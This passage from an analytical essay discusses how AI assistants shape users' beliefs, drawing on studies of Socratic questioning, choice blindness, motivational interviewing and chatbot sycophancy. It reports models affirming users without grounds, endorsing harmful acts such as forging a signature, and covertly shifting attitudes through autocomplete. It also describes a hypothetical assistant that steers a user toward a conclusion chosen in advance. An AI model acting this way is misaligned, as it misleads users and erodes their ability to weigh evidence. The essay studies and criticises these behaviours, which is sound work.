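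### Evidence from therapy

When Padesky gave her 1993 lecture, nobody had studied Socratic questioning in cognitive behavioural therapy. There has been little research since then, and its findings are mixed.

The best-known result comes from Braun, Strunk and colleagues (2015), whose work Padesky summarises. They found that therapists' use of Socratic questioning early in treatment for depression predicted how patients' symptoms changed from one session to the next, even after accounting for how patients rated their relationship with the therapist. Vittorio, Braun and colleagues (2021) then studied which patients benefit most, using trained observers' ratings of therapists who treated 55 adults with major depression. Overholser and Beale (2023), in *The art and science behind socratic questioning and guided discovery*, conclude from the scant research that patients with a pessimistic bias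 in their thinking benefit most. That would make sense, since these patients have more mistaken beliefs for questions to uncover. But nobody randomly assigned patients to receive more or fewer questions, so the link may arise because patients who are ready to examine their beliefs draw more questions from a therapist and also recover faster.

The results for PTSD look almost like the reverse. Farmer, Mitchell and colleagues (2017), in *Fidelity to the Cognitive Processing Therapy Protocol*, rated 533 taped sessions with 68 survivors of interpersonal trauma from two randomised trials. The therapists' skill in Socratic questioning didn't predict change from session to session, but over the whole course of treatment, patients whose therapists were highly skilled at it improved more in PTSD than other patients did, and no more in depression.

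The raters may simply have given high marks to therapists who were good at everything. The other ratings count somewhat against this, because skill at dealing with certain beliefs in the recommended order also went with greater improvement in PTSD, but attention to homework and encouragement of natural emotion did not. Still, the team tested several skills against several outcomes, so one or two of the links could be due to chance. Farmer's doctoral dissertation (2016), on the same therapy, found that how well therapists delivered the therapy's supposedly critical components didn't predict change in PTSD. The veterans' trial plan calls skill in Socratic questioning "highly predictive" of improvement, but these results don't support so strong a claim.

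Overholser and Beale report that there is no research on how patients have improved by the end of therapy. Farmer and colleagues did compare patients before and after treatment, but the claim seems fair for depression, where the evidence covers only the change from one session to the next. Any claim that Socratic questioning produces lasting recovery from depression is therefore a guess. Experts may also be less attached to the method than its reputation suggests. In *Evaluating the role and proposed benefits of the Socratic Method in CBT*, Clark, Egan and colleagues surveyed 13 researchers who specialise in the therapy, and the answers suggested that the method is potentially useful but not essential.

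These studies also compare therapists who question more, or more skilfully, with therapists who do so less, rather than with therapists who explain well. Heiniger, Clark and Egan (2018), in *Perceptions of Socratic and non-Socratic presentation of information in cognitive behaviour therapy*, came closer to comparing questioning with explaining. They showed 144 people videos of staged therapy for panic disorder, in which the therapist either explained the information or drew it out with questions. Viewers preferred the questions and found them more helpful. They also thought the therapist who asked questions supported the client's autonomy more, and said they would be more likely to do the tasks in that therapy.

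But the viewers weren't patients, and nobody measured whether either therapist changed a belief. People's preferences are a particularly risky guide for AI, because people highly rated Costello and colleagues' model when it argued for a conspiracy theory.

### Assistants that ask instead of telling

The experiment by Liu and colleagues on everyday setbacks gives the most direct recent evidence on AI-written questions. On a seven-point scale, belief in the negative thought fell by 0.29 points after neutral information, 0.58 after sympathy, 0.77 after questions about the evidence, and 1 point after sympathy followed by questions. It is a little worrying that sympathy lowered belief so much, since it contained no evidence.

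The questions did seem to improve people's reasoning. After reading the reply, participants wrote a more balanced thought, which coders scored from 0 to 3 without knowing which reply the participant had read. "My friend may just be busy" would earn a 2, because it offers another explanation with little evidence. To earn a 3, participants had to separate what they knew from what they had inferred and reach a balanced conclusion. The average score was 1.40 after neutral information, 1.80 after sympathy, 2.02 after questions, and 2.34 after sympathy followed by questions.

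Participants also found questions on their own the most preachy, pressuring or disrespectful, rating them 3.41 out of 7, compared with 2.67 for sympathy and 2.84 for the combination. The difference isn't large, but it appeared even though the researchers had removed any wording that sounded like criticism or correction. An assistant that opens with "What evidence do you have for that?" may seem to be cross-examining the user, however carefully its developer has chosen the words. These results suggest that an assistant should combine its questions with empathy, as Padesky's therapists do.

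The replies in this experiment were fixed texts, so nobody could answer the questions and get a response. When a text asks what evidence points to another explanation and then ends, the reader can't change the writer's mind, and may take the question as a leading one, a polite hint that the thought is wrong. The experiment also had no reply that plainly told people their conclusion didn't follow, so it shows that questions can do better than vague remarks about stress, but not that they do better than a clear correction.

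Chatbots that hold real Socratic conversations exist, but studies of them have mostly tested feasibility. *SleepPathfinder* reports on whether people with sleep problems can and will use one, and the study planned for Socrates 2.0 is also a feasibility study. Neither design can show whether asking people questions changes their beliefs more effectively than telling them the answer.

Questions alone may do poorly at correcting false beliefs about the world. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand told a model to persuade conspiracy believers without evidence or reasoning, most of its effect disappeared. An assistant that only asked questions would also supply no evidence, and a user who has watched twenty videos about tracking chips probably can't supply the counterevidence either. The student could, because most of the facts relevant to her belief were about her own life.

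A fair trial would randomly assign people who hold the same false belief to an assistant that asks them questions, one that tells them the answer with sources, or one that tells them the answer and then asks what they think of it. A month later, the researchers would check what each person believed and whether they could explain why. They should also test some true beliefs, since people could be led to abandon those by the same kind of questioning.

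## When a conclusion is the user's own

The conclusion a user reaches may not be their own, even if the assistant asks questions instead of arguing. Suppose a user tells an assistant that his wife thinks he drinks too much. He has two or three pints most evenings and doesn't see a problem, but he agrees to talk it over. The assistant has already decided what he should conclude. It asks when drinking last led to an argument, how he feels the next morning, what his daughter would say about it, and what would improve if he cut down. It doesn't ask what he would miss, or whether he and his wife also argue when he is sober. Eventually he writes, "I suppose I do drink too much," and the assistant praises him for working it out.

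Calling this conclusion Martin's own could mean that he said it before the assistant did, that it feels like his idea, or that he holds it for reasons he has weighed, and would give it up if those reasons turned out to be bad. Martin did say it first, and it probably feels like his, but he has weighed only the evidence the assistant asked about.

Who first stated a conclusion matters least in deciding whether it is the user's own. If Martin had read the same sentence in a leaflet, kept a diary of his drinking for a month and then agreed with it, the conclusion would be more his than the one he typed. People can also feel that a view is theirs when someone else has supplied it. That makes the feeling of ownership an imperfect test, although it seems more important than who spoke first, and designers of assistants might be tempted to measure it because they would only have to ask.

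### Defending a choice one didn't make

Choice blindness is people's failure to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. When participants turned back to the first page, a hidden slip of paper had reversed the meaning of two statements. Someone who had agreed that the state should be free to monitor email now seemed to have agreed that it shouldn't. The researchers then asked participants to explain their answers.

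Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally against their original view at least once. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing the reversals. Even when participants had chosen an extreme end of the scale, they missed nearly a third of the reversals. Those who accepted a reversal could give reasons for "their" view, but the reasons can't have produced it, because minutes earlier they had given the opposite answer.

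People who mistake an altered answer for their own may still hold it a week later. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested this in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* with 140 people at a Swedish university. A tablet moved two of each person's answers to the other side of a 100-point scale. Half the participants only had to confirm their answers, and the other half also had to explain them. Participants accepted 52% of the altered answers. On a new questionnaire a few minutes later, people who had only confirmed an altered answer had moved about 17 points further towards it than people who had corrected one, and those who had also explained it had moved about 26 points further. A week later, 41% of the accepted answers were still on the opposite side from where the person had started, compared with 12% of the unaltered answers.

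A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results. People were less confident about the answers they accepted, so some of these views were probably loosely held. But it is a little alarming that giving reasons strengthened the false answer, since an assistant would normally ask for reasons to find out whether a user has thought something through.

People may defend a view that isn't theirs and still not act on it, though studies of voters differ on this. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered voters' survey answers before a Swedish election so that their overall score favoured the coalition they opposed. Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to justify. Afterwards, 10% had switched coalitions and another 19% had become undecided. But Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment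 on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no such shift before an Argentine election. In their online version, which 3,106 people finished, participants missed 55% of the altered answers, but only 5% changed their vote, compared with 3.9% in a group whose answers were left alone. Participants were also less confident in altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the change.

The effect may be strongest when people have little at stake. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI replies and then explain their choice. In 200 cases, the reply they had rejected was shown as the one they had chosen, and they missed 91% of these swaps. One person had picked a reply explaining that the "morning star" is Venus, then praised the other reply as "specific and accurate", although it described Lucifer as a planet. A rater's explanation is therefore weak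 evidence of why they preferred a reply, and developers use ratings like these to build the reward signal.

### Arguments people supply themselves

Martin accepted the conclusion and supplied the arguments for it himself. Psychologists call this self-persuasion. Strandberg and colleagues describe a 1954 experiment in which Irving Janis and Bert King had people argue for a prediction about, for example, how many cinemas would still be open in three years. People who argued for the prediction moved towards it more than people who hadn't, and were more confident.

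*Quick question or intensive inquiry*, a study of anti-alcohol posters, gives three explanations for why self-persuasion works: people check their own ideas less carefully than other people's, they don't resist because they don't feel pressured, and they choose the reasons they find most convincing. According to earlier research summarised in *Train to sustain*, one or two arguments that people thought of themselves could persuade them more than ten better ones from someone else. The advantage shrank when people had to think of many arguments, perhaps because they ran out of good ones.

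This is awkward for anyone who favours guided discovery, because it means people can be moved by a worse argument if it is their own. The questioner can also influence which arguments people think of. *Vaccinating to Protect Others*, a study of young adults in Poland, steered participants towards particular kinds of reasons for getting vaccinated, and some kinds worked better than others. Martin's assistant did something similar when it asked about his daughter.

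AI writing tools can have this effect without asking the user anything. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes them in more detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, people wrote a short essay on standardised testing. Some saw autocomplete suggestions that favoured the tests, while others read a list of the same arguments before they started. The suggestions shifted opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than the list did. Opinions shifted even among people who accepted none of the suggested words. Most participants denied that the tool had influenced them, and in the second experiment a warning about its bias made no difference.

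Nobody yet knows how long this shift lasts. The denials fit with *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of 1,291 writing sessions and interviews with 19 writers. The writers often built on the AI's ideas before working out their own, but still felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

But a feeling of ownership isn't always mistaken. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote a paragraph giving their opinion and then edited an AI version. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. Some of them were probably right, since a good editor can often express someone's view better than they can. However, they would have felt much the same if the AI had changed the view.

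### What philosophers require

Philosophers who write about autonomy mostly ask what makes a desire or value a person's own, but their answers can be adapted to beliefs. One influential answer is that a desire is a person's own when they reflect on it and identify with it. Gerald Dworkin once held a view of this kind, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he later required only that the person be able to ask whether they identify with it. Martin meets both conditions, because he would say that he stands by his conclusion and he is able to ask whether he should.

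The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sets out the standard objection. Someone who manipulates a person may also distort that person's reflection. A second round of reflection could check the first, but it would itself need checking, and so on without end.

John Christman and Alfred Mele try to avoid the problem by looking at how the person came to have the desire. Christman's test, roughly, is whether the person would have resisted the process if they had paid attention to it. The person must be able to judge this without self-deception or anything else that blocks reflection. To apply the test to Martin, one could show him the conversation along with the questions the assistant chose not to ask. If he protested that it had never asked about the good evenings, the conclusion wouldn't yet be his. If he instead said he had needed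 someone to push him, that would count in favour of the belief being his own, but it wouldn't excuse the assistant, which couldn't have known he would react that way.

Mele's best-known example is about two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because she has come to value hard work. Beth is more relaxed, until brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values overnight. They now have the same values, but Beth's aren't her own, because the brainwashing bypassed her ability to control her mental life and left her with values she can't get rid of. Martin can still change his mind, so Mele's account explains what is wrong with brainwashing better than it explains what is wrong with a slanted conversation.

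Adapted to beliefs, these accounts suggest that a user should be able to question the reasons for a conclusion, accept how the assistant influenced their thinking once they know everything it did, and give up the conclusion if the reasons fail. Martin's case depends on whether he would accept the assistant's choice of questions.

He could also come to own the conclusion later. If he keeps a diary for a month and finds that most of the arguments with his wife do follow drinking, he will have his own reasons for what he said. But the assistant will still have treated him unfairly. The legitimacy of an influence depends on whether the assistant gave the user a fair chance to weigh the reasons at the time, and owning the conclusion later doesn't change that.

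### Motivational interviewing

Some counsellors deliberately do part of what Martin's assistant did. The psychologist William Miller developed motivational interviewing in the 1980s for people with drinking problems, and later refined it with Stephen Rollnick. Many of them are in two minds about drinking, and if a counsellor argues for cutting down, these clients tend to defend their drinking. So the counsellor asks questions that draw out the client's own arguments for change, which Miller and Rollnick call "change talk". The counsellor then repeats and explores those arguments more than the ones for carrying on.

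Critics object that the client may not know the counsellor is doing this. He hears mostly his own words, so it is hard for him to see that the counsellor selected them. Miller and Rollnick reply that the method doesn't trick people into doing what they don't want to do, and that a counsellor can't draw out a motive the client doesn't have. This defence is reasonable when a client has come for help with drinking less, but weaker when he hasn't decided whether he wants to drink less, because most people have some motive for almost anything.

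Miller and Rollnick also limit when a counsellor may steer a client towards a particular choice. Steering is less appropriate the more the counsellor personally stands to gain from that choice, and it is inappropriate if the counsellor also has power over the client. When a decision has no clearly right answer, such as whether to donate a kidney, the counsellor should stay neutral and explore both sides equally.

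These limits would rule out some uses of AI. A private clinic that sells treatment for alcoholism shouldn't run an assistant that draws out visitors' reasons for thinking they need it. A general-purpose assistant has less to gain from what Martin decides, but he asked whether he drinks too much, and asking him only for evidence that he does is a poor way to answer. If he had said he wanted to cut down and was struggling to stick to it, the assistant could have offered to go through his reasons for cutting down, and he would have known what the questions were for.

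### Checks for ownership

An assistant can't examine a user's history, as Christman's test requires, but it can look for signs that a conclusion isn't the user's own, such as the user being unable to give any reasons for it. Being able to give reasons doesn't show that the conclusion is the user's own, since people in the choice-blindness experiments readily gave reasons for views they had never held. Asking for reasons may also strengthen a belief, so the check could entrench a conclusion that isn't the user's own.

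Asking for the best argument on the other side is probably more revealing. Martin might struggle to give one, because the assistant never asked about anything that counted against its conclusion. If he said that he and his wife argued just as much during a dry month last year, the assistant would learn something, and perhaps he would too. None of the choice-blindness experiments described here tested this check, and a well-read user could pass it by reciting an objection they had never taken seriously. The assistant can partly guard against that by asking what would change the user's mind.

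Another check is whether the user still holds the view after some time away from the assistant. If Martin no longer believes his conclusion by the weekend, he was probably going along with the conversation. But a belief can last without being the user's own. Some of the altered answers in Strandberg and colleagues' experiment lasted a week, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that over a third of a chatbot's persuasive effect remained after a month. A delay is more useful if the user meets other evidence in the meantime, so the assistant could suggest that Martin keep the diary or ask his wife which evenings she had in mind.

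Finally, the user should have known that they could disagree. Martin may have felt that the assistant was waiting for a particular answer, and it praised him when he gave one, which suggests he was right. An assistant can make disagreement easier by saying at the start that either answer is possible and by not congratulating users on reaching one. But being free to disagree doesn't help users who don't know there is anything to correct. In Strandberg and colleagues' experiment, participants could press a "change" button at any time, yet they left half of the altered answers as they were.

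The assistant has a reason to go back over the evidence when a user fails one of these checks, though even a user who passes them all may have been steered. Putting every user through the checks would be tiresome, so they make most sense after a long conversation or before a decision that is hard to reverse.

### Beliefs held on trust

These checks seem too demanding for ordinary beliefs. Most people who believe that the planet is warming couldn't explain the evidence well, let alone give the best objection to it. British health guidelines advise drinking no more than 14 units of alcohol a week, and Martin's beers put him well over that. If the assistant tells him so, he will probably trust the assistant or the guideline. He hasn't weighed the studies behind the limit, and almost nobody who follows the guideline has.

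But trust can itself rest on reasons. "The people who wrote this know far more about alcohol than I do" is a good reason to believe a guideline, and Martin could give it up if he learned that a brewery had paid for the research. Askell and colleagues similarly compare relying on Claude to relying on a good doctor or an encyclopedia. They say such reliance is healthy if the source is reliable and people's trust responds to how reliable it is. So a user can own a belief without being able to defend it in detail, as long as they have good reason to trust its source.

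People's trust in AI often doesn't work like this. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer. They knew only that developers had trained it for the task, not that it was biased. When it disagreed with them, they switched to its answer about a third of the time. In Jones and colleagues' study, participants learned which assistant to trust only if they saw the right answers afterwards. Someone who takes an assistant's word about a drug interaction may never find out whether it was right.

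An assistant can help users trust it to the right degree by giving its sources, saying how sure it is, and pointing out its earlier mistakes. Users can also test it on subjects they know well, though an assistant that is good at tax law may still be poor at medicine. None of this makes users check everything, but it shows those who want to check where to start.

Martin can reasonably trust the assistant on the guideline and the known risks of exceeding it, but whether he drinks too much also depends on how much he enjoys drinking, what it does to his marriage and how much risk he is willing to take. The assistant could have given him the figure at the start and then asked about the good evenings as well as the bad ones.

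## Sycophancy: agreeing without grounds

Martin's assistant pushed him towards a view he didn't hold. A more agreeable assistant would have told him that two or three pints are nothing to worry about and that his wife was being unfair. He would probably have enjoyed that conversation more, but it would have been just as poor a guide to whether he drinks too much.

### What counts as sycophancy

Suppose a user called Owen describes his sister's messages, says she only gets in touch when she wants something, and asks whether he is right. The assistant agrees. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) propose checking for sycophancy by keeping the facts the same and reversing the user's opinion. If the assistant would also have agreed had Owen described the same messages but called his sister generous, it is responding to his opinion and not to the messages.

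A user's opinion is sometimes evidence. Owen has known his sister all his life, so an assistant should give his account some weight. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) describes sycophancy about facts as giving a user's assertion more weight than its evidence warrants. Under this description, the test is the support available at the time, not whether the answer turns out to be correct. An assistant that agrees with everyone is therefore sycophantic, even though some of its answers will be correct.

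An assistant can be sycophantic under this definition without wanting to please the user. Shapira and colleagues told four models from OpenAI and Anthropic either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. A user's false claim shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases. The models also followed false claims from other sources, and they followed an apparently credible source more often than the user. Some of what looks like flattery may therefore be a general tendency to accept claims in the prompt.

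Sycophancy can concern the user's conduct as well as facts. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this social sycophancy, meaning that the model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant replies "You did what's right for you", it has contradicted the user but still told them what they probably hoped to hear. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) measures three parts of this behaviour: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. An assistant can show none of these and still be sycophantic if it mentions mainly the facts that favour the user.

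Agreement is honest when the evidence supports it, even if it pleases the user. If nearly all the messages from Owen's sister ask for favours, the assistant should say so. An assistant can also be polite while disagreeing, and it can defer to a user's values without being sycophantic. If Owen would rather spend Christmas with friends because he likes a quiet holiday, the assistant can help him plan it without asking him to justify his choice. But if he is staying away because his sister "only wants the presents", his plan depends on a belief that could be false.

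### Validating a feeling and endorsing a belief

Empathy is the hardest of these to separate from sycophancy, because kind and sycophantic replies can sound much the same. Padesky's therapist showed empathy without sycophancy to the client who felt weird at the party. With Owen, an assistant could validate the feeling by saying, "It hurts to feel that your sister only wants you for favours," but saying "It's awful that she uses you like that" would endorse the belief.

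A simple check is whether the sentence would still be true if the belief were false. The first sentence passes because Owen is hurt whether or not his sister uses him. The second fails, and so does "Anyone would be angry at being used", which sounds like a remark about anger but presupposes that she uses him.

Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral responses as implicit approval, so even a careful reply can mislead. The assistant may have to add that it can't tell from one message whether Owen is right about her.

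These findings don't justify making assistants colder. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, sympathy alone made a negative thought less believable. Cheng and colleagues gave some people a warm, human-sounding reply and others a neutral, machine-like one, and the tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt. How right they felt depended instead on whether the reply approved of what they had done.

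Some people want validation for its own sake. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' discussions of ChatGPT, found that some treated its validation as an accessible source of therapeutic support. Others lost motivation when they realised their confidence had rested on flattery. An assistant that validated feelings and was honest about beliefs could give the first group much of what they value without causing the second group's disappointment.

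### Why agreement isn't neutral

One might defend agreeing with users as the respectful default, because people are entitled to their beliefs and an assistant that agrees seems to interfere less than one that objects.

Leaving a belief alone is different from supporting it. If Owen asks for help with an email about Christmas and the assistant just writes it, his belief about his sister stays roughly the same. If the assistant tells him he is right about her, he will reasonably become more confident, because the agreement looks like a second opinion from an informed outsider. That change in confidence is a change in belief. If the assistant then agreed with his sister too, both of them would be more confident, though at least one of them is wrong.

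Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested how sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots affected the attitudes of 3,285 people on four political topics. Brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with disagreeable chatbots made them less extreme and less certain. People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. The one-sided choice of facts accounted for the change in attitudes, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation.

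So sycophancy can't be defended as respect for the user's autonomy, because it undermines that autonomy. When someone asks for another view and the assistant only repeats theirs, they unknowingly lose the chance to weigh a different one.

### A rational user and a chatbot that picks the evidence

People like to hear that they are right, but sycophancy would be a problem even if they didn't. Batista and Griffiths (2026) show this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* by imagining a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence but doesn't know how the chatbot chose it.

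The user has already seen some evidence, d₀, and gives each hypothesis h a probability. She tells the chatbot one hypothesis, h*, which is more likely to be one she finds probable. The chatbot gives her a new piece of evidence, d₁, and she updates with Bayes' rule:

P(h | d₀, d₁) = P(d₁ | h) × P(h | d₀) / P(d₁ | d₀)

The user updates her confidence in a hypothesis by multiplying it by how likely the new evidence was under that hypothesis, then dividing by how likely the evidence was overall. An unbiased chatbot ignores h* and draws its evidence from the world, so after enough rounds the user settles on the hypothesis that best predicts the world. A sycophantic chatbot draws its evidence as if h* were true, but the user doesn't know this and keeps updating in the same way.

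Suppose 80% of Owen's sister's messages ask for a favour if he is right about her, and 40% do if she is an ordinary sister. He starts out 50% confident that he is right. Each message that asks for a favour doubles the odds that he is right (0.8 divided by 0.4), and each one that doesn't cuts them to a third (0.2 divided by 0.6).

In fact she is an ordinary sister. Owen pastes in a year of her messages and asks the assistant to go through ten of them with him. If it picks them at random, about four will ask for a favour and six won't. The odds become 2⁴/3⁶, or 16 to 729, and his confidence falls to 2%. If it picks messages to support what he said, eight ask for a favour and two don't. The odds become 2⁸/3², or about 28 to 1, and his confidence rises to 97%.

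Every message is real and Owen's arithmetic is correct, but he mistakenly treats the ten messages as a fair sample. The assistant would have shown him eight requests whether or not his sister uses him, so the messages give him no evidence of whether she does. If he had known how the assistant chose them, he would have stayed at 50%.

Batista and Griffiths also prove that such users learn nothing on average. Suppose half of the people in Owen's position state the suspicion and half state the kinder view. After one message chosen to fit the view they stated, the first group's average confidence in the suspicion is 58% and the second group's is 42%, so the overall average is still 50%. In the general proof, averaging over the hypotheses that users state produces the term in the denominator of Bayes' rule, so the two cancel and leave P(h | d₀), the belief they started with. But each person who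 keeps talking about the same hypothesis grows steadily more confident in it.

Users who know that a chatbot may be sycophantic are only partly protected. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated 10,000 conversations at each of several levels of sycophancy. Some of the simulated users, who were ideal reasoners, became 99% confident in a falsehood even when the chatbot could state only true facts. Fewer did so if they knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic. These warned users were more vulnerable to selected truths than to fabrications, probably because selection is harder to detect. However, the simulated users had no other source of information, whereas Owen could ask his mother.

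### The number experiment

Batista and Griffiths then tested their prediction on 557 people, using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them. Most people think of a narrow rule, such as "goes up by two", but the actual rule was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, participants stated a hypothesis, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and received another sequence from a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. All the sequences were supposed to fit the true rule, but the chatbot's instructions for choosing them varied.

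| Chatbot's instructions | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the hypothesis and use a random list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Contradict the hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Validate the user enthusiastically | 11.8% | Not given here |
| Confirm the hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| None beyond running the task | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used the ordinary chatbot. Someone who believes the rule is "goes up by two" and sees 8, 10, 12 has no reason to reconsider, whereas a random set of even numbers soon refutes the idea. People who used the ordinary chatbot, which wasn't told to flatter them, did about as badly as those who used the one told to confirm their ideas.

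The evidence for an effect on confidence is stronger than the evidence for an effect on discovery, although more people in the random group left before giving a final confidence rating. The gap in discovery between confirming and contradicting sequences could easily be due to chance. The puzzle also favours the theory because its true rule is broader than most first guesses, which makes confirming examples especially uninformative. The ordinary chatbot may have taken a stated hypothesis as a request for examples of it. That would still be a problem for Owen, who might not realise he had made such a request.

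### Conviction, apology and preference

Cheng and colleagues studied beliefs with more at stake. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but on average the models affirmed what the poster had done in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, which included lying and forging a signature.

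The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in one of these disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things.

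People who got the sycophantic replies felt more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points in the imagined disputes and 1.04 in the real ones. They were also less willing to repair the relationship, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points respectively. In letters to the other person, 50% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who got disapproving replies. Telling people that a human, not an AI, had written the reply didn't change these effects. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's perspective less, which may partly explain the effects.

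Participants still rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to use that model again. Some called it "objective" or "honest".

These experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they don't show whether people would have been better off without the conversation. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested this. Its 1,510 participants faced tasks such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or estimating a tax bill. They said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or went straight to the decision.

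The chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. Yet it moved people away from their leanings, narrowing the gap between the two sides by 0.22 standard deviations, and it made their answers more accurate on tasks that had a correct answer. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that the gap would widen. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more supportive, the favourable share rose to 77% and the narrowing effect almost disappeared.

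This is probably because 38% of the considerations still supported the other side, including some that people had overlooked. A mildly sycophantic assistant can therefore be better than none if the user would otherwise have thought about only one side. It is still worse than a balanced one, because more sycophancy led to less correction. As in Rathje and colleagues' study, the choice of arguments mattered more than flattery.

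I hesitate to apply the reassuring result to quarrels with a sister, because people have more pride at stake in them than in a tax calculation.

Participants also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This can be reconciled with the other studies. People seem to prefer approval to disapproval, but if an assistant already agrees with them most of the time, making it more sycophantic doesn't make it more appealing.

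### Reflexive contradiction

An assistant that opposes whatever the user thinks is responding to the user's opinion just as much as a sycophantic one, so developers can't solve this just by making assistants disagree more. Such an assistant would tell Owen that his sister is generous and tell his sister that she uses him. Bhalla and Gligorić found a mild version of this in Claude Haiku 4.5, which tended to lean against the side the user favoured on contested debate questions. In the number experiment, fewer people found the rule when they were shown sequences chosen to contradict them than when they were shown random ones.

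The greater danger is an assistant that ignores good corrections. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained small open models to keep a correct answer when a user pushed back without evidence. On a set of fact-checking questions, one model gave in 33 percentage points less often, but it also became about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when shown good evidence. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned against sycophancy accepted only 27% to 47% of users' correct suggestions. Those users gave no evidence and said they weren't sure, so some of the refusals were defensible.

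Larger models show a similar pattern. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions were correct. Opus 5's lower rate isn't clearly an improvement, because it also followed a credible source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

Resistance to sycophancy can also be a reaction to phrasing. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about everyday choices, such as what to name a cat. Many newer models agreed less often with "Luna is the better choice, right?" than with the plain question "Is Luna the better choice?" But when the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking the plain question, agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average.

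### What should change an assistant's mind

An assistant should change its answer when it learns something that bears on the question, such as a new fact, document or argument. It should also give weight to what the user is well placed to know. A user knows how often his sister rings him, but he is less of an authority on why she does. If a user says she is a pharmacist and that a dose is wrong, the assistant has good reason to check the dose again, even though it can't verify her job.

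By contrast, Owen gives the assistant no new evidence when he says for the third time that he is sure. An assistant that moves a little closer to his view with each repetition is counting the same evidence three times. Owen made a similar mistake when he treated hand-picked messages as a fair sample.

A bare "Are you sure?" contains no evidence, but it is a reasonable prompt to look again. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) put that challenge to four small open models after they had answered multiple-choice questions. One model had initially answered 66% correctly. When it could write a full reply, it gave up 14% of its correct answers and corrected 43% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy rose by almost 6 points. When it could write only a short reply, it corrected far fewer, and its accuracy fell slightly.

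According to Lee, such a challenge improves a model's accuracy if its initial accuracy is below c/(c + k), where c is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects and k is the share of its right answers that it abandons. The threshold for this model was 76%. A model that is usually right has more correct answers it could abandon, so when challenged it should recheck its reasoning and keep its answer unless it finds a mistake.

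The assistant should also say what changed its mind, so that the user can tell whether it was a fact or only the user's annoyance. If Owen adds that his sister has borrowed money four times since June and repaid none of it, the assistant should take his suspicion more seriously and tell him that the loans are the reason. If he writes only that he knows her and the assistant doesn't, it can agree and still say that most of the messages he pasted contain no requests.

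## Responding to delusions and distress

If Owen is wrong about his sister, evidence could probably change his mind, but it hardly affects some users' beliefs. Suppose a user called Ruth tells an assistant that the newscasters on television can read her thoughts. If the assistant agrees, she may take that as confirmation and become more certain and more frightened. If it replies that this is impossible, she may close the chat or decide that the assistant is on the newscasters' side.

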